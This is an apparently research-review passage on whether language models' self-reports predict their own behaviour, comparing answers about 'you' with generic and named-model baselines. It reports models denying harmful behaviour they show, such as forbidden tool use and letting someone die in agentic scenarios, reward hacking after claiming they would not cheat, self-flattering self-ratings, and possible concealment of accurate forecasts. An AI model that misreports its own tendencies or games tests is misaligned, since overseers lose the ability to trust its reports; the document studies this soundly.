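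In their written reasoning, models asked about "you" often stated a policy and then answered 0. When asked about a typical assistant, the same models estimated a frequency from general knowledge, for example that training on human feedback makes assistants defer to a confident user. When a model did give a graded answer about itself, its reasoning sometimes also described a population, with remarks such as "some instances of the AI would succumb". Such answers look like recitation of general knowledge about AI, even though the question was about the model itself, but written reasoning may not show everything that influenced an answer.

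A model's self-knowledge could also shape its answer about a typical assistant. Suppose a model gives in on 40% of law questions, knows this about itself, and assumes that other assistants are alike. It would answer 40 to both questions, so its self-advantage would be zero even though it has the knowledge the test was meant to find. This is quite plausible when the test item is in view, because the model can work through the exam question whoever the final sentence is about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes models' skill at predicting themselves to privileged access to their own learned abstractions, without any explicit awareness of their own processing. A model would have access to those abstractions under either wording.

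If a model's answers about "you" predict its behaviour more accurately than its answers about "a typical assistant", and the wording is otherwise matched, that is good evidence against pure recitation. A tie is harder to interpret. It shows that the word "you" added no accuracy, but both sets of answers may rest on a general theory of assistants, on the model's own case, or on a mixture. One way to tell is to score the generic answers against both the tested model's behaviour and that of other models. Answers based on a general theory should fit all the models about equally well, while answers based on the model's own case should fit its own behaviour best. Blandfort and Pawar found that even generic answers fit the model's own behaviour slightly better, so those answers may draw on some self-knowledge, but the difference is too small to suggest that the ties hide much of it.

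### Larger models and reasoning

On the four short-text evaluations that Blandfort and Pawar used to compare models by capability, the average correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. This comparison matters because an average over small and large models would hide any greater self-knowledge in the more capable ones. With the exact items shown, the correlation was +0.36 for frontier models and +0.32 for smaller ones, and it did not fall for frontier models when the question was about agents in general.

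The interval for self-reports is wide enough to include a real improvement. The researchers had expected to rule out an advantage of 0.05 or more, but they report that the test data did not allow it. They also replaced the two groups with a continuous measure of capability, each entry's own exam accuracy. Self-report accuracy correlated with capability at +0.48, which was not statistically significant with twelve entries (p about 0.12). Those entries come from only nine underlying models, so they provide less independent evidence than twelve separate models would. Item-informed self-prediction showed no trend (+0.04). If a larger study finds an effect of scale, plain self-reports are where it is most likely to appear.

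Tuning the settings to the frontier models would probably not have changed the results much, since choosing the best wording for each combination in hindsight raised self-report scores by an average of 0.07. However, that estimate comes from the smaller models.

Switching on reasoning did more than size, but it helped the generic question at least as much in the two models that improved. These are the changes in correlation when each frontier model went from no reasoning to low-effort reasoning, with the exact items shown:

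| Model | Change when asked about "you" | Change when asked about agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.19 | +0.28 |

Models seem to use the extra computation to read the items and work out what an assistant would probably do with them. If the computation gave a model better access to its own tendencies, the first column should have grown faster than the second. Reasoning also changes the behaviour that a model has to predict, and sometimes whether the model answers at all. Claude Sonnet 5 refused one form of the PropensityBench question with reasoning off and answered it with reasoning on. The study did not test higher reasoning efforts, which let a model rehearse a situation at greater length before predicting its response.

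### Other studies that change the subject

Few other studies ask a model the same question about AI assistants in general. The closest comparison concerns a model's current internal state, and it shows how a difference in wording can be mistaken for privileged access. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added patterns associated with particular words to the internal activity of two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told each model that a researcher might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. The models never said yes without an injection, but with one, Qwen said yes in up to 54% of coherent answers, depending on where in the network the pattern was added.

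In the third-person version, the researchers injected the pattern into the same model but showed it a transcript of a conversation with another AI model and asked whether that other model had received a thought. The injected model had no evidence about the other one, so any yes was a side effect of its own injection. At many layers of the network, it said yes to this question as often as it did about itself. Without the third-person question, its yes answers about itself would have been counted as successful detection.

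At some early layers, the model said yes about itself much more often. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence of direct access, but the third-person prompt was much longer because it contained a transcript. When they wrote an equally long prompt about "yourself", the yes rate fell to about the third-person level. When they instead used a short third-person prompt, about a second AI called "Chat", the third-person rate rose well above its level with the long prompt but often stayed significantly below the rate for "you". They say the gap's sensitivity to wording has made them less confident in their original reading.

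Even the remaining gap does not show what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which the prompt alone, without any injection, pushed four open models towards a concept. The models often classified these cases as injections too, which suggests that they were responding to something unusual in general, not specifically to tampering.

Other studies do report a self-advantage, but against different baselines. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as the fifth word, on tasks chosen because models answer them differently. Without any special training, models on average predicted their own responses better than other models did (p = 0.021). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation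 from a model of another family that gave the same answer. Neither comparison keeps the same model answering and changes only whom the question is about, so the advantage could come from running the prompt through the same network, regardless of the subject.

One experiment by Naphade and colleagues would be easy to extend with a generic-subject question. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and recorded what it chose after reasoning. They then had it answer without reasoning, either by making a choice or by predicting what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were. The model may have some grasp of its own later decisions, or a request to predict the result of careful thought may simply produce a more careful answer. Asking what a typical assistant would decide after reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

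Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose work *Can LLMs Introspect?* reviews, avoided the problem by fine-tuning models to weigh the features of a choice according to randomly generated numbers. Knowing how assistants usually choose could not help the models identify these weights, yet they reported them accurately. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still have drawn on facts stored during fine-tuning instead of observing a decision as they made it.

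## Reading a difference in level: self-flattery and denial

The correlations in the last section measure only how a model's answers order the conditions, not the level of those answers, which is how often they say the behaviour happens overall. Models give systematically different levels when asked about "you" and about a typical assistant, but this difference does not necessarily show self-knowledge.

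### Level and order

In this invented example, two models give the same answers, shown in the first two rows, when asked how often they would give in to pushback.

| | History | Chemistry | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about a typical assistant | 20% | 30% | 45% | 31.7% |
| Answer about "you" | 5% | 15% | 30% | 16.7% |
| Measured rate, model A | 5% | 20% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Measured rate, model B | 20% | 35% | 40% | 31.7% |

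The answers about "you" are 15 points lower in every subject, so the two sets rank the subjects identically. Each set correlates at +0.92 with the behaviour of either model, and the self-advantage is zero. On level, the answers about "you" are right on average for A and 15 points too low for B. Both models' answers apply the same discount, which happens to match A's behaviour. Someone who tested only A might mistake this match for self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge in the level, a researcher would need to test many models and find that those with the largest discounts give in least.

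People show the same split. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes a study in which 90% of eligible students said they would vote in an election. Other students, given a few facts about each of them, predicted 67%, and 61% voted. The self-predictions were far too high, but they separated voters from non-voters about as well as the peers' predictions did (correlations of 0.51 and 0.48). In another study, students put their own chance of helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group. They predicted that other students would help 72% of the time when alone and 50% in a group, and the real rates were 50% alone and 23% in a group. Their predictions about others were more than 20 points too high but came close to the real drop, which their predictions about themselves missed.

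### The measured shift

Blandfort and Pawar found that on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, asking about "you" instead of asking the generic question lowered the predicted rate by 15 percentage points (interval 11 to 19) when models had only a description, and by 9 points (7 to 12) when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, it raised the predicted rate by 7 points with only a description and by 2 with the exact items. The table shows the signed bias (the average of predicted minus measured rates) in percentage points.

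| Evaluation | Description only: "you" | Description only: generic | Exact items: "you" | Exact items: generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −21 | −16 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −29 | −19 |
| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 | +7 | +5 |

The researchers added this analysis after they had opened the test data, so it is descriptive. They had predicted in advance only that self-reports would not exceed the measured rates on average, and that prediction held. Still, the shift was in the flattering direction on all six harmful behaviours, with and without the items, so it is unlikely to be chance.

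Self-flattery may not be the whole explanation. Asking about "you" instead of giving a description also lowered the predicted rate of handing an airline customer to a human agent by 27 points. Handing over is often the safe response to a forbidden request, although it could also count as a failure to help. Exam accuracy is the only evaluation on which a higher rate clearly reflects well on the model, so there is little evidence that models raise their answers when a higher rate would look better.

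The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, self-reports from a description were almost exactly right on average, while generic answers were 31 points too high. On MASK with the items shown, models overstated their own lying by 15 points and that of agents in general by 28. Across all nine evaluations, the generic question reduced the average bias from −19 to −7 points with a description and from −9 to −2 with the items. But its mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error, was slightly higher, at 27 points against 25 with a description and 24 against 23 with the items. Blandfort and Pawar call the generic question with items the best-calibrated form they found. That is true of the average bias, where overestimates and underestimates cancel, but a particular generic answer isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

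Models also tend to report similar levels, as A and B do in the example. On sycophancy, a model's self-reports averaged 9 points below its measured rates, and the other models' self-reports averaged 8 points below those same rates. On PropensityBench, both gaps were 32 points.

### Self-ratings in other studies

Most recent studies also find that models overrate themselves, but few include the comparison needed to tell whether models overrate only themselves or AI assistants in general. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared the altruism 24 models claimed with what they showed in their choices. On average, the models claimed 77.5% and showed 65.6%. The same gap would have appeared even if they had rated AI assistants in general just as generously.

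*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports level and order separately. Models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it, and every model overestimated its overall success rate. The study measured order by AUROC, the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed. Claude models became less overconfident over successive releases, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

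A cleaner comparison changes only who gave an answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options to a multiple-choice question, with the option presented as either the assistant's answer or the user's. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but they totaled between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for the user's. Since the total includes all the wrong options, knowing the right answer can't explain the difference.

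Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners who expect the same of everyone else guess 0, so a lower guess implies more faith in the other players' reasoning. In the 21 models that Kim classed as self-aware, guesses fell by an average of 15.6 points when the opponents changed from humans to other AI models, and by only another 1.2 when the opponents were described as AI models "like you". Kim concludes that these models rank themselves above other AIs. However, the classification excluded models whose typical guess rose in the last step, which contributes to that result. Twelve of the 21 also typically guessed 0 against other AIs, so their guesses could not fall any further. The game provides much stronger evidence that models rate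 AI above people than that they rate themselves above other AIs.

Some models overrate themselves, while others underrate themselves. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models judge their own answers against those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% when the true figure was 66%, but weaker models often preferred other models' reasoning even when their own answer was correct.

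### Constant denial

A model can shift its answers down so far that they no longer rank the conditions. In constant denial, it answers exactly 0 for every condition. Nearly every model did this on PropensityBench, so the average bias of −42 points is close in size to the average rate at which the models used the forbidden tool. It also happened in the agentic misalignment scenarios when models could read the complete prompt and emails, although some models' measured rates reached 85% in the scenario about letting someone die.

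Such answers never vary, so their correlation is undefined. A researcher can drop these cases, which leaves an average over only the models that gave varied answers, or score them as zero, as Blandfort and Pawar did. Scoring them as zero better reflects how useful the answers are, since a row of zeros doesn't help anyone find the risky conditions. But it treats a model that refuses to estimate like one that estimates badly, so the number of constant sets should be reported with the average.

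### Attempts to get past denial

A forced choice removes the option of answering 0. Blandfort and Pawar showed models two situations and asked in which one they were more likely to take the action. Neither answer requires the model to admit to a rate, and choices over many pairs rank the situations without showing how likely the action is in any of them. The average correlation rose from +0.04 for direct self-reports to +0.22, and on PropensityBench from 0.00 to +0.21. The gain depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between +0.39 and +0.45 with reasoning on, but +0.26, +0.12 and +0.01 with it off. The two Llama models were also close to zero. The added information may not be specific to the model answering, because the generic question did about as well on PropensityBench (+0.26) without a forced choice.

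Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, apply a similar idea to personality questionnaires by pairing statements that sound equally desirable. They found that the trade-off between reducing flattering answers and recovering the traits of interest varied by model.

Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the PropensityBench question in slang and added a clause saying that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick then gave nonzero answers for 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at about +0.47. The other models kept denying the behaviour or gave answers unrelated to it. Llama 4 Maverick repeated its answers reliably in a second batch, but the researchers scored both batches against the same 23 measured rates, so the correlation could still be due to chance, especially as they had tried several wordings. On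 sycophancy, no wording improved Llama 3.3 70B's answers. Across all the variants, pushing models to give more nonzero answers tended to lower the correlation.

The list experiment is a survey technique that hides individual admissions. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. Others see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the average count rises from 2.0 to 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Blandfort and Pawar adapted the technique to lists of behaviours and ran it on the six smaller models and four evaluations, with 100 runs per condition. The rates estimated this way had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (−0.09 to +0.10).

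Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, got a positive result with the same technique. Asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never agreed that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified, but adding any of these statements to a list raised the number of items it said it agreed with. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" did not, so the increase was not caused by the longer list alone. The two results are compatible because a technique can draw out more admissions without making them informative about behaviour. Chupilkin measured a level, which is whether models agree with an opinion at all, while Blandfort and Pawar needed the counts to rank situations by how the model would act.

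A related technique, randomized response, tells the respondent to let chance decide some answers, so that no single "yes" is an admission. It recovered information about sycophancy from one model, but the information came from how often the model chose the evasive option, not from franker answers.

Explaining the test in more detail made some predictions less accurate. When Blandfort and Pawar told models exactly how they measured reward hacking, including that it meant picking a wrong answer for points, the Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to 0% and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. On PropensityBench, five of the six smaller models still answered 0 everywhere after reading a full description of the mounting pressure. The extra detail improved predictions only for exam accuracy, which involves no misconduct.

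### Modesty, policy or misreport

One explanation is that developers train models to describe themselves in reassuring terms. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, asked 41 models to respond to statements such as "my emotions get out of control", first as themselves and then as a typical person. On an endorsement scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models least willing to claim such states scored 0.19 on the distress statements as themselves and 0.47 as a typical person. They could produce the content but did not apply it to themselves. In a larger sample of open models, bigger models claimed fewer such states only after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, which suggests that training is a cause. But that training had almost no effect on average, because some models claimed far more of these states after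 it and others far fewer. The comparison with a person is also inconclusive, since a model that truthfully reported no distress would show the same gap.

Training can also make self-descriptions less flattering. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave harmfully rated themselves as more harmful. Flattering self-ratings are therefore not a fixed feature of language models, although the harmful training may have changed the self-ratings directly.

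The model may also be stating a policy instead of a forecast, as discussed in the last section. "I would not" may accurately describe what the model would endorse, much as the students who expected to vote probably meant it. This fits the stronger denial after a fuller description, because clearer misconduct calls for a firmer refusal. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that models say they would never cheat on a task and then do so. It suggests that a model might reject cheating in the abstract but still treat a particular test as a game in which unusual solutions are allowed.

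The model might also have an accurate forecast and conceal it. The failed list experiment is some evidence against this, since hiding individual admissions should have made it easier to answer honestly, but a model that recognised the technique could keep its count low. All three explanations predict the same row of zeros, as does a lack of information about its own rates, so more questioning is unlikely to distinguish between them. Blandfort and Pawar propose training a probe on an open model's internal activity to test whether it contains the model's real rates while the model answers 0. Finding them would rule out a lack of information, but it would not show whether the model was concealing the rates or had answered a question about policy instead.

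## Asking about other named models and scoring every answer against every model

If a model's answers describe that model in particular, they should fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of other models. Identity transfer tests this without new questions. A researcher scores each model's answers about itself against every model's measured behaviour and checks which model they fit best. Each comparison uses the same answers, so wording cannot explain a difference between the scores.

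### Reading the grid

In this invented example, each cell shows how well the row model's answers about itself correlate with the column model's behaviour.

| Answers about itself from | Behaviour of A | Behaviour of B | Behaviour of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.70** | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.50** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows how well each model predicts itself. It averages 0.60 and the other six cells average 0.30, so the self-advantage is 0.30. Every diagonal cell is the highest in its row and column.

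Suppose the diagonal cells were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 and the rest stayed the same. A's answers would still fit A better than they fit B or C, but this would not be evidence of self-knowledge, because A is the easiest of the three to predict and B's answers would fit it even better, at 0.50. B would predict its own behaviour better than A or C could, but only because B is the best predictor of every model. The diagonal would average 0.30, the same as the other cells. Averaging over the whole grid cancels differences in how predictable the models are and how well they predict, because each model supplies one row and one column. The cancellation is only approximate when cells are missing, for example because a model answered 0 to everything.

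Blandfort and Pawar filled in this grid for their twelve entries, using the answers models gave when shown the exact items. On the frozen test split, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour. (The same answers averaged +0.24 in the earlier table, probably because that average counts constant answers as zero and this one skips them.) On the tuning split, the own-model advantage had come mainly from PropensityBench (+0.21) and exam accuracy (+0.17), and the researchers predicted in writing that it would appear there again. On the test split, it was −0.11 for PropensityBench and +0.03 for exam accuracy. The advantage was no larger in the more capable models, whose answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

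The more alike two models are, the smaller the advantage a grid can show. If the rates of A and B correlate at 0.9, a perfect prediction of A will score 0.9 on B. Answers that correlate at 0.40 with A, and match B only because B resembles A, will score about 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36 on B, so the advantage is 0.04. If the two models' rates correlate at 0.2, the same answers will score about 0.08 on B, and the advantage is 0.32.

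If the answers had been about the answering model alone, they should have scored roughly 0.15 on other models overall. This estimate comes from the same multiplication, with the accuracy of the models' self-predictions on each evaluation multiplied by the correlation between a model's behaviour and the cross-model behaviour mean, then averaged over all the combinations. The answers actually scored +0.25, so they seem to contain a good deal of information about how assistants in general respond to those items.

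### Other models' answers as a baseline

A related baseline predicts the target's behaviour from the average of the other models' answers about themselves. Like the cross-model behaviour mean, it doesn't require asking the target anything, and it leaves out the target's other reasoning setting. With the exact items shown, this average correlated with the target's behaviour at +0.35, compared with +0.24 for the target's own answers. On the eight evaluations covered by the written predictions, the average's correlation was higher by 0.11, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

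It would be easy to conclude that models know each other better than they know themselves, but averaging alone could produce the lead. Individual errors partly cancel when several predictions are combined. If $k$ sets of predictions have equal spread, each correlates at $r$ with the target's behaviour, and any two correlate at $\rho$ with each other, then their average correlates with the behaviour at

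$$r_{\text{avg}}=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With ten models, $r=0.25$ and an assumed $\rho=0.45$, the average has a score of 0.35. In the grid, a single other model predicted the target no better than the target predicted itself. A fairer test of self-knowledge would compare the average of ten models that include the target with the average of ten that don't.

The lead was also larger where models share more of the behaviour, as on exam accuracy (+0.62 against +0.43) and reward hacking (+0.53 against +0.29), so other models' answers should be a good guide there. On DiscrimEval, where much more of the behaviour is specific to one model, the two scores were close (+0.29 against +0.26). On MASK and τ² transfer, the target's own answers were ahead by a few hundredths at most. For someone who only wants a forecast, the cause of the lead doesn't matter, and asking ten other models is the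 better method on most of these evaluations.

When models saw only a description of the situation, the average of the others' self-reports was also a poor predictor, at +0.10 against +0.04 for the target's own. Among the six smaller models, self-reports on DiscrimEval correlated more strongly with one another (+0.74) than with the behaviour of the model that gave them (+0.35). For exam accuracy, the figures were +0.38 and +0.12. Sampling error explains only part of this gap. It lowers the correlation with measured behaviour but not the correlation between two reports. However, even dividing 0.35 by 0.71, roughly the lowest noise ceiling the researchers accepted, gives only 0.49, which is still well below 0.74.

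### Stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy

Psychologists who study how well people judge one another ran into the same problem. In 1955, Cronbach showed that a single accuracy score for a judge mixes four components. Two concern the overall level of the ratings. The other two are stereotype accuracy, which is knowing which traits are stronger or weaker in people on average, and differential accuracy, which is knowing how a particular person departs from that average pattern. A judge can describe someone they have never met fairly well, because most people resemble the average person.

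More recent work divides accuracy in a similar way, into normative and distinctive accuracy. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a study of first impressions, separates the two by controlling for the average person's profile when it compares a judge's impression with the truth about the target. The accuracy that remains is distinctive accuracy, which concerns the target as an individual.

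For language models, the mean behaviour across models can serve as the equivalent of the average person. Blandfort and Pawar calculated partial correlations, which measure how well a model's answers track its behaviour after controlling for that mean. The partial correlation was +0.04 (interval −0.06 to +0.14) for self-reports from a description and +0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) for predictions made with the items in view. The second result was mostly due to sycophancy (+0.21) and DiscrimEval (+0.15).

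This is among the more favourable results for self-knowledge in the study, since the answers contained information that the average behaviour of other models did not. However, the cross-model mean is an imperfect summary of what assistants have in common. A model could read an item carefully, notice something that would sway many assistants, and improve on the mean without knowing anything about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore treat a positive partial correlation as necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge. Running the same calculation on answers about a typical assistant would help test for this, because careful reading should produce a similar partial correlation there.

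### Asking about a model by name

In the pushback test, a named-subject question could read "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would Llama 3.3 70B change its answer?" If a model can describe individual models, its answers should change with the name, and the changes should match real differences in behaviour. If it also has self-knowledge, its answers should be most accurate when the question names the model itself.

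Blandfort and Pawar put such questions to the six smaller models, asking each about all six, including itself. These tests used the tuning split and gave only descriptions of the situations. On PropensityBench, every model denied that any other model would show the behaviour, with almost no variation between conditions. The denial discussed in the last section therefore also occurs when the question names another model instead of saying "you". On sycophancy, the answers varied a little but did not track any model's behaviour. Answers differed clearly between named models only on exam accuracy.

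| Model named in the question | Correlation of its own answers with its accuracy | Average correlation for the other five models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.07 | +0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.31 | +0.08 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| **Average** | **+0.16** | **+0.15** |

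Llama 3.3 70B was the worst of the six models at predicting which subjects are hard for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 4 Maverick had a clear advantage when asked about itself by name, but each correlation covers only 34 exam subjects and could easily be off by 0.2 or more. The averages are more reliable, and they are almost equal.

Named questions are less useful when the answering model learned little about the named model in training, as may happen with a recent release that hardly any text had covered by then. A model may also fail to connect its own product name with itself. Blandfort and Pawar also put named questions to Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the six models tested. Unlike those six, it gave graded answers on PropensityBench, and these correlated at up to +0.83 with the behaviour of one named model. But its predictions for different names correlated with each other at up to +0.82.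 Across four evaluations, they fitted the named model no better than the other models, with differences between −0.03 and +0.05. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions reflected how assistants behave in general better than the six models' predictions did, but they were much the same for every name.

### The answerer signature

The researchers then repeated the named questions on exam accuracy and PropensityBench, this time showing the models the exact items. The exam accuracy results now looked like self-knowledge. Answers about the model's own name correlated at +0.41 with its behaviour, while answers about other names correlated at +0.21 with the behaviour of the models named.

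To check this, Blandfort and Pawar scored model A's answers about model B against A's own behaviour. The correlation rose to +0.28, so the answers matched A's behaviour slightly better than B's. They call this an answerer signature, a trace of the answering model that appears in its predictions whichever model the question is about.

The signature probably arises because a model has to read an exam question to predict whether another model will answer it correctly. Suppose GPT-5.4 nano has to make this prediction about Llama 3.3 70B for a chemistry question. Reading the question triggers much of the same processing as answering it, and this processing favours one option. If the prediction depends on how strongly it favours that option, the prediction will be high for questions that are easy for GPT-5.4 nano and low for those that are hard for it, even though it was asked about Llama. A bare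 description of an exam subject contains no question to process, which fits the near-tie of +0.16 and +0.15 in the earlier test.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the signature accounts for most of the apparent self-knowledge. On PropensityBench it accounts for nearly all of it, since a model's answers about its own name scored +0.27 against its own behaviour and its answers about other names scored +0.25. The evidence is weaker for exam accuracy, where own-name and other-name answers differed by 0.20 and rescoring the other-name answers closed only 0.07 of that gap. The remaining 0.13 appeared only when the model read its own name. It could reflect self-knowledge, or the other names could have made the model's estimates worse by leading it to adjust for reputations it barely knows. Blandfort and Pawar ran this test only on the tuning split, and the identity-transfer advantage on these same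 two evaluations disappeared on the test split, so the 0.13 may disappear there too.

Whether an answerer signature counts as self-knowledge depends on how the term is defined. It involves privileged access, because an outsider who reads the same exam question cannot run it through GPT-5.4 nano. But the model does not seem to treat the result as information about itself, since it uses the result just as readily to predict Llama. Blandfort and Pawar call this information procedural, meaning that it comes from running the item. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly says that a model has privileged access when it simulates its own response, but that introspection in a strong sense also requires it to represent something about its own processing, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". The paper notes that judging the sentiment of a sentence also depends on a model's internal activity but is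 not considered introspection.

A signature can make predictions more accurate when the model sees the exact situation it will face. It doesn't help when a developer asks about a general tendency, or about situations nobody has written down yet, which is where self-reports would save the most work. Anyone using named questions with items should therefore score each answer against both the named model and the answerer. Answers about a model's own name need to beat both scores before they suggest anything beyond a signature.

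### Altered activations and the third person

In Lederman and Mahowald's injected-thought experiment, described earlier, the answering model's internal state also affected its answers about others. The altered models often reported an injection in another model as readily as in themselves.

As further controls, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen about plainly false claims. At one setting where Qwen said yes much more often about itself than about the other model, it also said that it could feel its hands in 29% of its coherent answers. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16%. Without an alteration, it always answered the cow question correctly. Both rates were lower than the rate for injected thoughts at the same setting, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence that some real detection remains. The third-person question is still the closest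 of these controls because it keeps the subject matter and differs only in whom it is about and in prompt length, though the difference in length later weakened their confidence.

Researchers disagree about whether altering a model simply makes it more likely to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Godet, who found that alterations pushed models towards yes on questions they would normally answer no. The shift was about as large for unrelated questions as for questions about injection. Lederman and Mahowald tried 20 ordinary questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and found little sign of a general tendency to say yes. In their models, the alteration usually made yes less likely. These models' tilt towards yes seems limited to prompts that resemble the injection prompt, so unrelated factual questions would not reveal it.

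Even a model that said yes only about itself might not be monitoring its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that a simple rule that outputs yes whenever activity exceeds a threshold could also detect alterations reliably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, however, reports an argument that detection is the strongest existing test of its kind, because the injected pattern has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. A pattern for "bread" might make a model talk about bread, but it gives the model no obvious reason to report tampering. The third-person results weaken that argument, since the same patterns also led models to report tampering in a system that nobody had touched.

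### A teammate's knowledge and one's own

Changing who a question is about can also reveal the opposite pattern, in which models do worse on questions about themselves. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game about players who move objects between containers in a room. The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Players see everything that happens in the room, but only while they are in it. At the end of each scene, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a container. It can then pass without penalty, or give up half a point to ask a player for information or tell a player something.

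Ackerman tested 28 models. Without written reasoning, the most recent ones matched a group of ten people at working out what their teammate knew. None did much better than chance at recognising that they might lack information themselves. To find out whether having to choose an action caused these failures, Ackerman used the same scenes to ask six of the models directly whether "you" or B knew for certain what the container held.

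| Model, without written reasoning | Correct about itself | Correct about its teammate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 52.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.5% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| **Average** | **61.5%** | **95.0%** |

The gap is large partly because Ackerman chose models that had already had some success in the game, mostly on the tasks about other players. In a second group, the seven weakest models still available, the averages were 73.8% and 86.4%, so the gap was much smaller and the weaker models did better on questions about themselves.

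The scenes also require different inferences. When the teammate is out of date, the text describes somebody swapping the object after B has left, so the model only has to infer that B missed an event in the story. When the model itself is out of date, the text describes only "you" leaving while others stay behind. The model has to infer that something might have happened that the story doesn't mention, which is harder whoever the story is about. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, including a reminder that things can happen while "you" are out of the room, the average score for choosing the right action in the self-knowledge scenes rose from 53.2% to 91.9%.

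Written reasoning also helped, and with it several recent models reached the human level on the self-knowledge scenes. Models tended to do better when their reasoning called the player "I" rather than "you", but when they used "I" very heavily, they also tended to insist repeatedly that they knew the answer. Ackerman interprets the results as showing that models have a specific weakness in treating themselves as players subject to the same rules as everyone else.

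Most tests in this field look for a different ability. Everything the model needs to know about player A is in the text, so an outsider could answer just as well, and a perfect score would not show privileged access. The experiment is more useful as a warning about subject swaps, because a low score on "you" may come from a harder inference rather than a lack of self-knowledge. A matched version would tell the whole story from the viewpoint of a character called A, leave out the same events, and ask whether A knows what is in the box. If models still did better with "A" than with "you", the word "you" would be the source of the difficulty.

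## Comparing the model with outside observers who have the same information

The baselines so far have changed the question or rescored the model's own answers. The baseline in this section has an outside observer make the predictions instead of the model. It is hard to give both the same evidence and to find an observer who uses it as well as the model does.

### Matching the evidence and the reader

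Suppose a model reads a record of its past responses to pushback, then correctly predicts its response in 70 of 100 new exchanges. If an equally skilled reader with the same record gets 62 right, the model's real advantage in predicting itself is 8 percentage points. Comparing the model with observers who differ in skill or information would give a different impression of that advantage.

| Observer | Correct out of 100 | Apparent self-advantage |
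|---|---|---|
| Equally skilled, without the record | 55 | +15 |
| Equally skilled, with the record | 62 | +8 |
| More skilled, with the record | 75 | −5 |

Comparing the model with the observer who lacks the record makes its advantage look almost twice as large as it is, because the model gets credit for evidence that anyone could have used. Even a model with no private information would beat this observer by 7 points. Comparing the model with the more skilled reader hides the benefit of its private information, because that reader gets so much more out of the record that it outscores the model.

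Researchers can easily leave out evidence by accident when they brief the observers. The target may have seen earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from the developer, or its own reasoning before the answer, which the observers never received. The people in Morris and colleagues' study, for example, had memories that their observers lacked. Skill is harder to match than evidence, since a model's exam score doesn't show how well it extrapolates from a table of another model's rates.

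### An analyst with the model's own record

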